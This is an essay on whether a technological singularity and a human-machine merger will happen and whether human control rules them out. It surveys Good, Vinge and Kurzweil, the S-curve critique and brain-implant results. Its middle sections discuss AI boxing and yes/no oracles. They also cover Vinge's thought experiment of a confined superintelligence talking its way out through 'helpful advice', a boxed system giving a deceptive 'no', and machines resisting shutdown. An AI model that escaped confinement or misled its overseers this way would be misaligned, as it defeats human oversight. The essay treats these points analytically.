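# Will human and machine intelligence merge in a technological singularity, and does human control rule it out?

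## What the singularity means, and what the master-slave objection says

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which intelligence greater than ours makes change too fast, or too deep, for unaided people to follow. The idea goes back to mathematicians of the 1950s and 1960s. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularized a version in which people and machines merge into one intelligence. Some critics doubt that machines could ever think, and others doubt that progress can go on speeding up. Critics who raise the master-slave objection concede a good deal about what machines might do, but argue that machine intelligence will stay within whatever limits people set, because people build machines, own them and tell them what to do.

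How well the master-slave objection answers predictions of a singularity depends on what "singularity" means, and people who predict one do not all mean the same thing.

### Four accounts of the singularity

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary, Ulam's (1958) *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, the mathematician and computing pioneer, about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making in how people live. These seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer go on living in the ways familiar to us. Ulam describes the conversation in one sentence of a long memoir, in his own words and without a date. The sentence does not mention thinking machines, and the two men seem to have been talking about technology in general.

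The British statistician Irving John Good brought machines into the discussion. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, which is close to what later writers call a superintelligence. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and philosophers have since recast his reasoning as a formal argument.

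Good also answered two objections to it. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that nobody needs a machine as intelligent as a man, since human reproduction is an easier way to make a brain. Good agreed that such a machine would not be worth the cost, but thought that for twice the cost it could probably be ultraintelligent. The second objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that the machine could improve itself bit by bit, by acquiring new equipment, until nobody would recognise it. He thought all this would more likely than not begin in the twentieth century, but it did not.

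In the paper's best-known sentence, Good calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers who quote Good often drop the proviso, as Gizmodo has pointed out, but it brings human control into the theory from the start. Good treats docility as a condition for safely leaving further invention to the machine, not as a reason to doubt the explosion, which he has already said would "unquestionably" follow. In his sentence, people do not yet know how to control the machine they have built and are counting on it to tell them.

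Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the event its present name and widened the ways in which it might come about. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

1. Computers may become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with the people who use them, may wake up as a single superhuman entity.
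3. Links between people and computers may become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists may find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

Vinge thought any of these would be enough for a singularity, and he expected one of them between 2005 and 2030. He considered superhuman intelligence essential. In his view, faster technology alone, which is all that Ulam's sentence describes, would bring a glut of riches but no singularity.

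Vinge used the term Intelligence Amplification for work on networks and on links between people and computers. He suspected that it was an easier route than artificial intelligence because it builds on minds that already function. He had hoped it would also be safer, but he became unsure because amplifying a few individuals might create a sinister elite, and because humans have evolved a tendency toward deadly competition that a mind built from scratch might lack.

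Kurzweil makes the merger of people and machines central to the singularity, rather than one of several routes to it. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. In his account, the merger of our biological thinking with our technology culminates in the singularity, after which no distinction between human and machine will remain. (The chapter also quotes Good's famous sentence, but stops just before the proviso.) Two decades later, *The Singularity is Nearer* gives a more specific mechanism. Kurzweil expects nanotechnology to extend the brain with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud around 2045, and writes that this event "is what I mean by the Singularity".

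Kurzweil borrows the term "singularity" from mathematics but insists that it is a metaphor. In the function y = 1/x, y grows past every finite limit as x approaches zero, and at zero the function has no value. A quantity that doubles every year also becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date. Kurzweil forecasts this kind of growth, so his singularity is a period of very steep growth with no break in it.

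In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil 2002), the philosopher Max More distinguished three senses of "singularity". The first is a "wall", beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future. The second is a "surge", a fast but continuous transition out of the human condition. In the third, which More took from the roboticist Hans Moravec, machines advance beyond humans, who have no guaranteed place. More and Kurzweil both favoured the surge. Kurzweil's reason was that people who have joined with their technology will understand changes that would baffle us now, so only unenhanced people will be unable to follow them.

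### Explosion and merger are separate predictions

Good's theory describes an intelligence explosion but not a merger of human and machine intelligence. He expected people and machines to work in a very close, "symbiotic" relationship before the first ultraintelligent machine, such as a chess player using a computer as rough paper. Once the ultraintelligent machine exists, people are no longer needed to improve it.

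A merger without an explosion is just as easy to describe. Suppose that surgeons learn to connect a brain to a computer so closely that the patient cannot tell which of the two did a given piece of thinking, but that each improvement to the connection is harder to find than the last. People would have merged with machines without an intelligence explosion. Kurzweil expects both, but his wording in *Reinventing humanity* separates them, since he writes of the merger "coupled with" a sudden explosion in machine intelligence. Evidence for either one is therefore not automatically evidence for the other. A working brain implant, for example, does little to show that machines will soon design their own successors.

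*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a scholarly survey, describes the singularity as the turn after which the development of AI is out of human control and hard to predict. If loss of control is part of the definition, then showing that people will keep control is enough to rule out a singularity, however intelligent machines become. Good's docile machine would not count, even though it would be vastly more intelligent than we are. It seems better to ask first whether an intelligence explosion or a merger will happen, and then whether anybody will be in control of it.

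### The objection, step by step

Written out as an argument, the master-slave objection runs as follows:

1. People design, build, own and direct every machine.
2. Whoever designs, builds, owns and directs a machine can keep its intelligence within limits of their choosing.
3. People will choose limits that fall short of a singularity, and will go on enforcing them.
4. Therefore machine intelligence will stay short of a singularity.

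The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The first is a fair description of most of the history of machinery, but it would stop being true after the first ultraintelligent machine, because Good wrote that ultraintelligent machines will design all the rest. Anyone who presses the objection against Good therefore has to hold that the people who design the first machine can also control its descendants, or that they will never let it design any. Engineers can assess the second premise, since it concerns what people are able to do. Engineering can't establish the third, because it concerns what people will do, including people in rival firms and countries.

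The master-slave objection is not enough to rule out Kurzweil's merger. A master and a slave are two separate parties, but Kurzweil predicts a technology that will be "indistinguishable from ourselves". If he is right, there will be no separate machine to direct. The objection also needs the premise that people will always keep themselves distinct from the machines they control. Control does not guarantee this, because someone in full command of a machine may well decide to merge with it.

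No one is known to have coined the name "master-slave objection", which covers a family of related arguments that different people have made at different times. Ramkarran's (2023) column *The Singularity*, written for the Guyanese paper Stabroek News, is sometimes mentioned in connection with the objection but does not contain it. Ramkarran writes that singularity arrives "when human and machine become united", then allows that it could happen simply because computers grow complex enough to think, which involves no union. The column also covers profits, jobs and the fear that advanced systems might resist a shutdown. The words "master" and "slave" also recall historical slavery, and *Beyond the Command* (2021), a feminist study of machine design, argues that building machines to be wholly subservient invokes slavery and colonialism and presents such relations as legitimate.

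### Programming, will and permission

People who think human control will keep machine intelligence bounded give at least three different reasons, and refuting one may not refute the others.

The argument from programming is that a machine does only what people have put into it, so it cannot outgrow them. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a large artificial neural network that learns from experience through positive and negative reinforcement, so that instructing it would resemble instructing a child. The designers of such a machine put in a capacity to learn, but much of what it later knows comes from elsewhere, so it may come to know more than they do, as a pupil may come to know more than a teacher. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that people also choose what to reinforce, but that choice mainly controls what the machine tends to do, and only loosely controls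 how clever it becomes in doing it.

According to the argument from will, a machine has no aims of its own and so will not act against the people who direct it. Conscious Entities' *It's not Intelligence* (2016), a post on a philosophy blog, makes a similar but more careful argument. It treats agency, computing speed and original imagination as separable, so an AI with agency would not automatically have the other two. If "slave machines that lack agency" can supply speed and imagination, people can use those machines as readily as any rebel AI could. This is a reasonable point about the balance of power, but it leaves open how capable slave machines could become. If they can do everything an agent can do except want things, they can design better machines, and a person who asks them to do so has started Good's explosion without any machine disobeying.

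In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted that people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines, and that the result might be Utopia or extermination. The important thing, he wrote, would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings". He did not think machines would simply come without aims. On that view, builders have to make a machine willing to serve, and they could fail.

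The argument from permission is that people decide which machines to build, run and improve, so they can stop before they lose control. It does not depend on the nature of programs or on machines lacking a will. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes an early version from 1951, in which the computing pioneer Alan Turing said people might keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Turing raised this only to say that even then we should feel greatly humbled, because the machines might still think more intelligently than we do. Good (1962) wanted there eventually to be only one such "oracle", under United Nations control, because several machines might come into conflict. Club Troppo's *thoughts on artificial intelligence* (2017) argued that an AI becomes powerful in human affairs only if people let it make decisions without oversight, and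 that it becomes the master once it has the political power to set rules for people to live by.

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) presents a more guarded, current form of the argument. It opposes picturing people as onlookers once machines can improve themselves. Whether self-improvement runs on its own, under close human guidance or somewhere in between will be, the paper argues, "more of a choice rather than an inevitability". This claim is about machines that hold their knowledge in structured form, unlike today's neural networks with their billions of numerical parameters, which the paper acknowledges are difficult or even impossible for people to understand or control. The choice therefore depends on how engineers build the machines.

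The usual answer to the argument from permission appeals to rivalry. Vinge held that every advance in automation brings such a military, economic or even artistic advantage that a law against it merely ensures that somebody else gets there first. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) argues more mildly that even a foolproof method of control would have to be enforced across the whole world, against the military motives of nations and the commercial motives of firms. Neither work shows that such enforcement is impossible, but they do establish that the argument from permission is a prediction about human politics and that its defenders have to support it as one.

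### Ability, aims and permitted actions

These disputes concern three things that human control might limit: how capable machines become, what they aim at, and what people allow them to do. *The Singularity Controversy* collects methods for limiting each. Banning research that could lead to superintelligence would limit machines' capability. Building human values into a machine would limit its aims. Sealing it inside special hardware, or letting it answer only yes or no, would limit what it is allowed to do.

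A drug company could keep a system that outperforms every living chemist on an isolated computer and allow it to answer only yes or no. This would severely restrict the system's actions without reducing its ability or revealing its aims. If the system answered "no" about a promising compound for some reason of its own, the answer would look the same to the chemists as an honest adviser's "no".

This matters for the objection because only a limit on machines' ability directly stops an intelligence explosion. Showing that machines will have no hostile aims makes an explosion less frightening but no less likely. Limits on what machines may do help only if people use them to forbid designing better machines.

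Vinge also argued that the bounds interfere with one another. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters, and over several such years the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. On this argument, restricting a machine's actions becomes less effective as the machine becomes more able. But the thought experiment assumes that the prisoner wants to get out, which the argument from will denies, so it cannot refute someone who relies on both arguments together. Vinge also thought that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine plainly inferior to unrestricted ones, and that competition would favour the unrestricted machines. He gave no evidence for this trade-off, and a rule about whom a machine serves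 need not make it worse at, for example, chemistry.

Vinge found the obedient machine an attractive dream. He described a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's capabilities, which could satisfy every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. In this scenario the human has complete control, yet machine intelligence far exceeds the human level. Vinge added that he might wish to become such a being himself. If the slave could grant that wish, human and machine intelligence would merge on the master's order.

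## Kurzweil's forecast of a merger by 2045

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's forecasts for 2029 and 2045. He expects AI to match people at every kind of task by 2029. By 2045, he expects people to have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold "by merging with the intelligence we have created", which would also require some way of joining machines to brains. He bases both forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, a claim about the pace of technology.

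### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technology speeds up its own development. Engineers use each generation of tools to design the next, and better tools let them do it faster. Success also attracts money, which increases the rate of growth.

His best evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. For each machine he plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, after adjusting for inflation. The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966. By 2001 it was doubling every year. On a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line, Kurzweil's points curved upwards.

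Kurzweil accepts that any one way of building computers improves slowly, then fast, then levels off as it runs out of room for improvement, so its progress follows an S-shaped curve. But he counts five technologies in succession: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each time one stalled, engineers moved to another and the overall trend continued. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the fifth. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

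To forecast human-level AI, he estimated the brain's computing capacity. He assumed a hundred billion neurons, each with a thousand connections, and 200 calculations per second in each connection, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 would buy that much capacity around 2023. Kurzweil thought human-level AI would also need the right software. He expected much of it to come from scanning the brain and copying its methods, eventually with "nanobots", robots the size of blood cells that would travel through the brain's capillaries. His 2005 book predicted that a computer would be able to pass for a person in conversation by 2029.

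For the merger, similar devices would link virtual neurons in the cloud to the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that does most of our reasoning. People could afford more of these neurons each year as computing became cheaper.

### Does the arithmetic reach 2045?

In a June 2024 interview, Kurzweil forecast a millionfold gain in intelligence by 2045. That takes 20 doublings, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. At his rate of one doubling a year, a process that starts in 2024 would finish in 2044, a year before his forecast date. A billionfold gain takes 30 doublings, so it would have had to start by 2015.

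The fit depends heavily on the doubling time. The millionfold gain arrives in 2054 if each doubling takes 18 months, and in 2064 if it takes two years. The formula that Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth-century data implies a doubling time of about eleven months by 2024, but actual progress seems to have been slower. His formula gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second for $1,000 in 2000. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2025 for $1,999, performs about 3.4 million billion operations per second, by Nvidia's figure for its least precise arithmetic. Per dollar, that is about 19 doublings in 25 years, or one every 15 or 16 months. At that pace, the 20 doublings needed for a millionfold gain would take until about 2050, and counting only more precise arithmetic would push the date later.

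This calculation also treats a doubling of computing power as a doubling of intelligence, although nobody has a unit for intelligence. Kurzweil answers that software improves too. In a reply to critics, he cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. The example is impressive, but it is a single mathematical task with a clear measure of success.

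### Telling an S-curve from an exponential

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argued that Kurzweil had mistaken the early part of an S-curve for endless exponential growth. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, used the standard formula for an S-curve:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ is the time at which growth is halfway there, and a sets the steepness. Long before the halfway point, the 1 in the denominator is tiny beside the other term, and the formula is almost the same as M·e^(a(t − t₀)), a pure exponential. With the values Modis used for illustration (a ceiling of 100, a midpoint at year 50 and a steepness of 0.1), the two curves compare as follows:

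| Year | S-curve | Exponential | Exponential is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.7% |
| 20 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5% |
| 30 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 14% |
| 40 | 26.9 | 36.8 | 37% |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 100% |
| 70 | 88 | 739 | 739% |

For the first twenty years both quantities grow about sevenfold, and ordinary measurement error would hide the difference between them. Modis thinks nobody could confuse them once they are 15 per cent apart, which happens when the S-curve reaches about 13 per cent of its ceiling. The S-curve can then grow only about another sevenfold.

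Kurzweil does not dispute the mathematics so far. Modis then adds a rule of thumb that a growth process cannot seriously affect society until it has passed roughly a tenth of its ceiling. Computers already affect society a great deal, so by this rule they can improve perhaps another tenfold, but not a millionfold. The rule is based on a few cases, such as American oil production and world population, and Modis's own forecasts show how easily a forecaster can predict a ceiling that does not exist. In 2005 he expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 per cent of the population within ten years, but more than two-thirds of the world's population is now online.

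Kurzweil replied in the same volume, *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. He pointed out that he had described S-curves himself, and that his law covers only information technologies, which excludes several of Modis's examples, such as GDP and deaths from AIDS. Calculations per second per dollar had shown no slowdown up to 2008, and he estimated that the laws of physics allow a trillions-fold improvement.

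Modis had anticipated part of this reply. He argued that a succession of small S-curves itself forms a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. Kurzweil dismissed the point as irrelevant, but it seems to me central to the dispute, because new technologies could keep arriving while each adds less than the last. Kurzweil's appeal to physics is a better answer. Early data cannot locate a ceiling, so the case for one must rest on something else, and physical limits are a reasonable place to look. They show how far engineers could go, but not how quickly they will get there or whether anyone will pay for it.

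Vinge, commenting on Modis in Eden and colleagues' volume, asked instead how much computing power and software a singularity requires. If the curve levels off above that amount, the leveling off wouldn't prevent a singularity.

### The chart of milestones

Kurzweil's 2005 book also has a chart of major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. One axis shows how long ago each event happened and the other shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, with the time between events shrinking towards the present.

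The line on Kurzweil's chart stops about thirty years before his book appeared. The blogger Kevin Drum (2005), in *The Singularity*, extended it to the month before he wrote and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. The technology writer Kevin Kelly discussed Drum's extension in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, on his site The Technium. He argued that such a chart makes a singularity look imminent no matter when it is drawn, and that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn one in 1800 and reached the same conclusion about his own time.

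The reason is partly that the chart's axis counts time backwards from today. If events happened 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years ago, each gap would be half the length of the one before, and continuing the pattern would put infinitely many events just before today. Modis suggests that the events themselves might follow such a pattern because people remember more of the recent past. When he was told that Facebook was as important as the internet, he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed.

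Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" because it isn't valid to extend a line on a chart with a logarithmic time axis. He agreed with Kelly that exponential growth is smooth and has no special point, but wrote that its effect changes. When the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists took an interest, but the same eightfold growth from 10 million transformed ordinary life. This is a fair answer to Kelly's claim that the singularity is a mirage, because whether a machine can do a scientist's job doesn't depend on the scale we use to draw its progress. But in giving this answer, Kurzweil concedes that the milestone chart shows only that change has sped up, so the chart can't support a date.

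The biologist PZ Myers doubted that the chart shows even that. In a passage quoted by the blog Other Side Reflections (2011), he objected to using mammals, primates and humans as steps towards the singularity, because the ancestry of cows has similar divisions and cows therefore kept pace with us for most of the chart. World of Weird Things' *ray kurzweil's exponential mythology* (2009) criticised Kurzweil for leaving out aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and spaceflight.

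Kurzweil answers the charge of hand-picking by saying that he drew on fifteen separate lists of key events, by different people, and found the same acceleration. But Modis, who compiled that data, says only twelve of the lists were independent. One had arrived without dates, which he supplied, and another consisted of his own guesses. His combined list includes the aeroplane, nuclear energy and Sputnik, which weakens the complaint about omissions. It doesn't answer Myers's objection, because it also includes the first primates, the first orangutan and the split between chimpanzees and humans. People who set out to explain how humans came about will choose human ancestors over those of other animals, even if they work independently.

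Modis also tested the trend by fitting an exponential and an S-curve to his milestones. The exponential put the next ones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with one every six days by 2022, whereas the S-curve put the next in 2033. Later, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he found that none of the exponential's early milestones had appeared. Someone who counts the AI models of the early 2020s as a milestone could reasonably disagree, but the prediction of one every six days is plainly wrong. Kurzweil's forecast therefore has to rest on the price of computing and on estimates of what a brain does.

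Piekniewski (2024), in *Singularity missed*, disputes those estimates, accepting the computing curve but objecting to the labels that match points on it with the brains of animals and people. Kurzweil usually replies that a large error moves the date only a little. With annual doubling, a thousandfold error would delay it by ten years, which is short in the history of technology but would move his 2029 forecast to 2039.

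### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves challenged the forecast's assumptions about software in 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarises their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, engineers must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. A detailed understanding by 2045 would require neuroscience to speed up enormously, but Allen expected it to slow down. He called the reason the "complexity brake", meaning that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make the next advance. A map of the brain would not be enough either. An engineer with a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would still not know how it flies, a comparison that also appears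 in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read his book. His main counter-argument, which he had already used against Kelly, was that the brain's design is far simpler than the brain itself. The genome contains that design, and Kurzweil estimated its size at 30 to 100 million bytes after removing repetitions, small enough for an ordinary computer. He concluded that the design is about a billion times simpler than the brain.

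I don't think this is enough to support his conclusion. A short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand. The rules of Go fit on a page, and people studied the game for thousands of years without mastering it. An adult brain also contains a lifetime of learning that is not in the genome.

AI developers mostly avoided this difficulty by training large neural networks on text and other data, without first working out how the brain thinks. This approach is closest to Allen's option of building an equivalent from scratch. The complexity brake therefore did little to slow the progress that matters for the 2029 forecast. It is a more serious problem for the 2045 forecast, because a device that extends the neocortex has to exchange signals with it, and the device's designers need to know what those signals mean.

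### The two dates as of late 2026

The 2029 forecast still has three years to run, and whether it looks likely depends on what counts as human-level ability. If a machine only has to pass for human in conversation, AI has arguably met the forecast early. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that people who chatted by text with both a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for five minutes picked the AI as the human 73 per cent of the time, though a longer examination by experts would be harder to pass. If a machine has to do everything that any human being can do, the question is open. AI systems now produce research-level mathematics and complete long programming jobs, which few of Kurzweil's critics expected by this date. But Kurzweil's own description of human-level ability includes moving physically through the world, so a system that works only through a screen would not meet it.

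IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* argues that most of Kurzweil's predictions have so many loopholes that they are almost impossible to falsify. But his May 2006 prediction that researchers would work out how the brain's several hundred regions operate "within about twenty years" can be checked. Twenty years have passed, and they have not done so. Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 therefore looks close to right about when machines would become capable, but mostly wrong about how they would become so.

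Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, is the best-known sceptic to have changed his mind. In 2007 he told *American Scientist* that Kurzweil's books were "an intimate mixture of rubbish and good ideas". In a 2023 podcast interview he said he had always thought machines could match human intelligence in principle, but had believed this was too far off to worry about. Recent systems had overturned that belief, which he found traumatic. His testimony carries some weight because he had spent decades arguing that real thinking was much harder than AI enthusiasts supposed. He now fears that machines will soon eclipse us, but he does not predict that we will merge with them, so his change of mind supports Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI but not the forecast of a merger.

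The 2045 date is nineteen years away, and the evidence for it is much weaker. Kurzweil expected workable nanobots by 2030. Today's implants let some paralysed people operate computers, but they are far from adding layers of neocortex. Cheaper computing alone won't close that gap, because the hard parts include surgery, the brain's reaction to foreign material and years of clinical trials. Kurzweil told Modis that his law applies only to information technologies, which would exclude much of what a merger requires.

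### A merger leaves no master and no slave

Kurzweil's merger would not involve the two separate parties that the master-slave objection assumes, because he regards the machines as an extension of us. He says that ours is "already a human-machine civilization" and that future intelligence will derive from human intelligence and continue that civilization. Someone who thinks partly with artificial neurons would not command them any more than the rest of us command our left hemisphere.

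Kurzweil doesn't rely on people keeping control in the ordinary sense. In 2001 he wrote that progress will get out of our control, and that it will dispel the "illusion that we have our hand 'on the plug'". He therefore rejects the argument from permission, which Modis defends by saying that people would "certainly refrain" from giving superhuman machines the power to overtake them. Modis adds that society restrains runaway trends even when nobody plans it. American deaths from car accidents rose steeply until the mid-1920s, then hovered around 24 a year per 100,000 people for decades, although the number of cars kept growing. But that restraint began only after cars had killed a great many people, and it worked because the public had time to react, which a fast-moving intelligence explosion might not allow.

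Kurzweil's answer depends on several assumptions, and the most doubtful concerns timing. He expects machines to reach human level in 2029 and people to merge with them in 2045. He also holds that a machine at human level will "necessarily soar past it". For sixteen years, machines would therefore be separate from people and increasingly more capable than them, and a merger in 2045 can't determine who is in charge before then. If people lost control in 2035, they might never get to choose a merger.

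Kurzweil also assumes that nearly everyone will join the merger. He predicts that superhuman intelligences will be "transcendent servants" to those who don't, meeting their needs with a trivial fraction of the machines' power. The relationship would still be one of master and servant, but the servants would be incomparably more able and would serve out of respect for their biological ancestors. Kurzweil gives no mechanism that would preserve this respect. Like the argument from will, his prediction depends on the machines' aims.

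Even people who merge could lose control of their own minds. If nearly all of a person's thinking happens in artificial neurons, the biological part may have little influence over decisions. A company that hosted most of a customer's thinking on its cloud computers would also have power over that customer, because it could slow the thinking down, alter it or end the service over an unpaid bill.

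## Brain implants and human-machine teams as tests of integration

A merger requires a connection good enough for a brain and a computer to think together. The person must also contribute something once connected, or the machine has taken over. Brain implants test the first requirement. Human-machine teams, such as a chess player consulting a computer, can test the second without surgery.

### From electrode to sentence

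A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain, or sends signals into it, and links it to a computer. The implants that have drawn most attention lately only read. The fullest account of one in daily use comes from Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*. Their participant, a man in his forties, has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that kills the nerve cells controlling the muscles. It has paralysed him and made his speech very hard to understand. His implant turns brain activity into words in five steps:

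1. Four arrays of 64 electrodes sit in the part of the motor cortex that controls the muscles of speech. Each electrode measures the voltage around it 30,000 times a second.
2. A computer looks for spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons use to signal. It counts one whenever the voltage falls past a threshold of 4.5 times its usual fluctuation, and it also measures the strength of the signal. This produces 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.
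3. A neural network turns those numbers into probabilities for each of the 39 basic sounds of American English, and for silence. It does this every 80 milliseconds.
4. Language models work out the likeliest sequence of words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000.
5. The words appear on a screen, and a synthesiser can speak them in an imitation of the man's voice before his illness.

To train the network, the researchers showed the man sentences and recorded his brain activity while he tried to say them. Brain signals drift from day to day, so the software keeps retraining the network in the background as he talks.

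The electrodes pick up his attempts to move his lips, tongue and jaw. He has to try to say a sentence before it can appear, and the result is partly a guess because the language models fill in what the signals leave unclear.

### What patients can do with implants

The man in Card and colleagues' study used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months, with no researcher present. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute, compared with 6.3 when he typed with a head-controlled mouse. He also kept a full-time job. When he copied sentences from a screen, the newest decoder got more than 99 per cent of the words right.

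Conversation was harder. He rated 53.3 per cent of his sentences as exactly right at the first attempt and corrected another 12.9 per cent himself. About 26 per cent were mostly right, and the remaining 8 per cent or so were wrong. He counted even small slips, such as "cat" for "cats", as errors. The equipment is also cumbersome. Wires run through his skin to a cart of computers, and his carers need about twenty minutes to set it up each day.

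Neuralink, the company Elon Musk founded in 2016, makes a wireless implant that had 21 users by January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). In the company's first speech results, announced in October, one participant with ALS reached 75 words per minute in the first week, with 5.8 per cent of words wrong, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026). The trial is meant to include about six people, mainly to check safety over a year. Neuralink has not said whether the participant was speaking freely or copying a text, and the UC Davis results show that this makes a large difference.

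Implants had already reached similar speeds in 2023. *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (江流川, 2026) compares Neuralink's result with two from that year. A Stanford team reached 62 words per minute with 23.8 per cent of words wrong, and a team at the University of California, San Francisco, reached 78 words per minute. In the three years since, the error rate with a large vocabulary has fallen by about three-quarters, while the top speed has hardly changed.

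Paradromics, a Texas company, implanted its first long-term device in June 2026. In September, the recipient, a woman in her sixties with motor neuron disease, used it to answer open-ended questions and talk to her grandchildren by telephone. The company quoted two sentences that the device produced without errors, but did not report its speed or overall error rate.

Other implants decode attempted hand movements. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes two paralysed people who typed by trying to move their fingers on an imaginary keyboard. The faster reached 22 words per minute with 1.6 per cent of words wrong. Synchron, a New York company, avoids opening the skull by threading its electrodes through a vein to a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. It reported in 2024 that none of the six patients in its American trial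 had died or suffered permanent disability because of the device within a year. In 2025 it showed a patient operating an iPad. Electrodes inside a blood vessel pick up a coarser signal, so Synchron's users choose items on a screen and do not produce speech.

Researchers usually report cursor control in bits per second, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. In *Рекорд мозга*, Antipov (2026) reported a Neuralink record of 11.32 bits per second. Tesla North puts able-bodied people using an ordinary mouse at 8 to 10. The man at UC Davis reached 2.90 with electrodes that surgeons had placed for speech.

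Some early implants worked badly. According to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*, only 10 to 15 per cent of the electrodes worked in Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, and 39 per cent in its second. Several of the fine threads that carry Arbaugh's electrodes had pulled out of his brain, and Neuralink restored much of his control by changing the software. A more routine problem is that signals drift, which forces users to stop and recalibrate. Łysoń (2026), in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, describes the company's attempt to fix this by training a decoder on more than 50,000 hours of its participants' brain signals.

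### Ten bits per second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, argued in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. They counted the choices that affect the outcome of a task. In typing, the choice of key counts because it changes the text, but how hard the typist presses it does not. A fast typist produces 120 words per minute, which is ten characters per second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits per second. Zheng and Meister found similar rates for tasks as different as memorising cards and playing video games.

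The same arithmetic gives a rough rate for the implants. The figures for smartphone typing and natural conversation come from a review of implant trials, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*.

| Activity | Words per minute | Bits per second (rough) |
|---|---|---|
| Typing by implant, faster of two people | 22 | 1.8 |
| Typing on a smartphone | 36 | 3.0 |
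| UC Davis speech implant, at home | 56 | 4.7 |
| Neuralink speech implant, first week | 75 | 6.3 |
| Fast typing on a keyboard | 120 | 10 |
| Natural conversation | 160 | 13.3 |

Errors would lower the implant figures a little. The cursor records don't belong in this table, because the usual formula for them treats every square of a grid as equally likely to be the target. On a grid of 196 squares, each correct selection counts as log₂(195), or about 7.6 bits, although the user has only moved a pointer to the square that lit up.

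In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Boxuan Jiang (2026), a biomedical engineer in Shanghai, separates how much a brain implant can record from how much its user can choose, confirm and express. Adding electrodes increases how much the implant can record and makes decoding more accurate, but it does not make the user decide sooner what to say next. Jiang is disputing people who want to merge with machines, who often argue that the fingers and mouth hold back a fast brain and that an implant with enough electrodes would let thoughts out at full speed. The UC Davis implant already takes 7.7 million voltage readings a second to recover fewer than five bits of speech.

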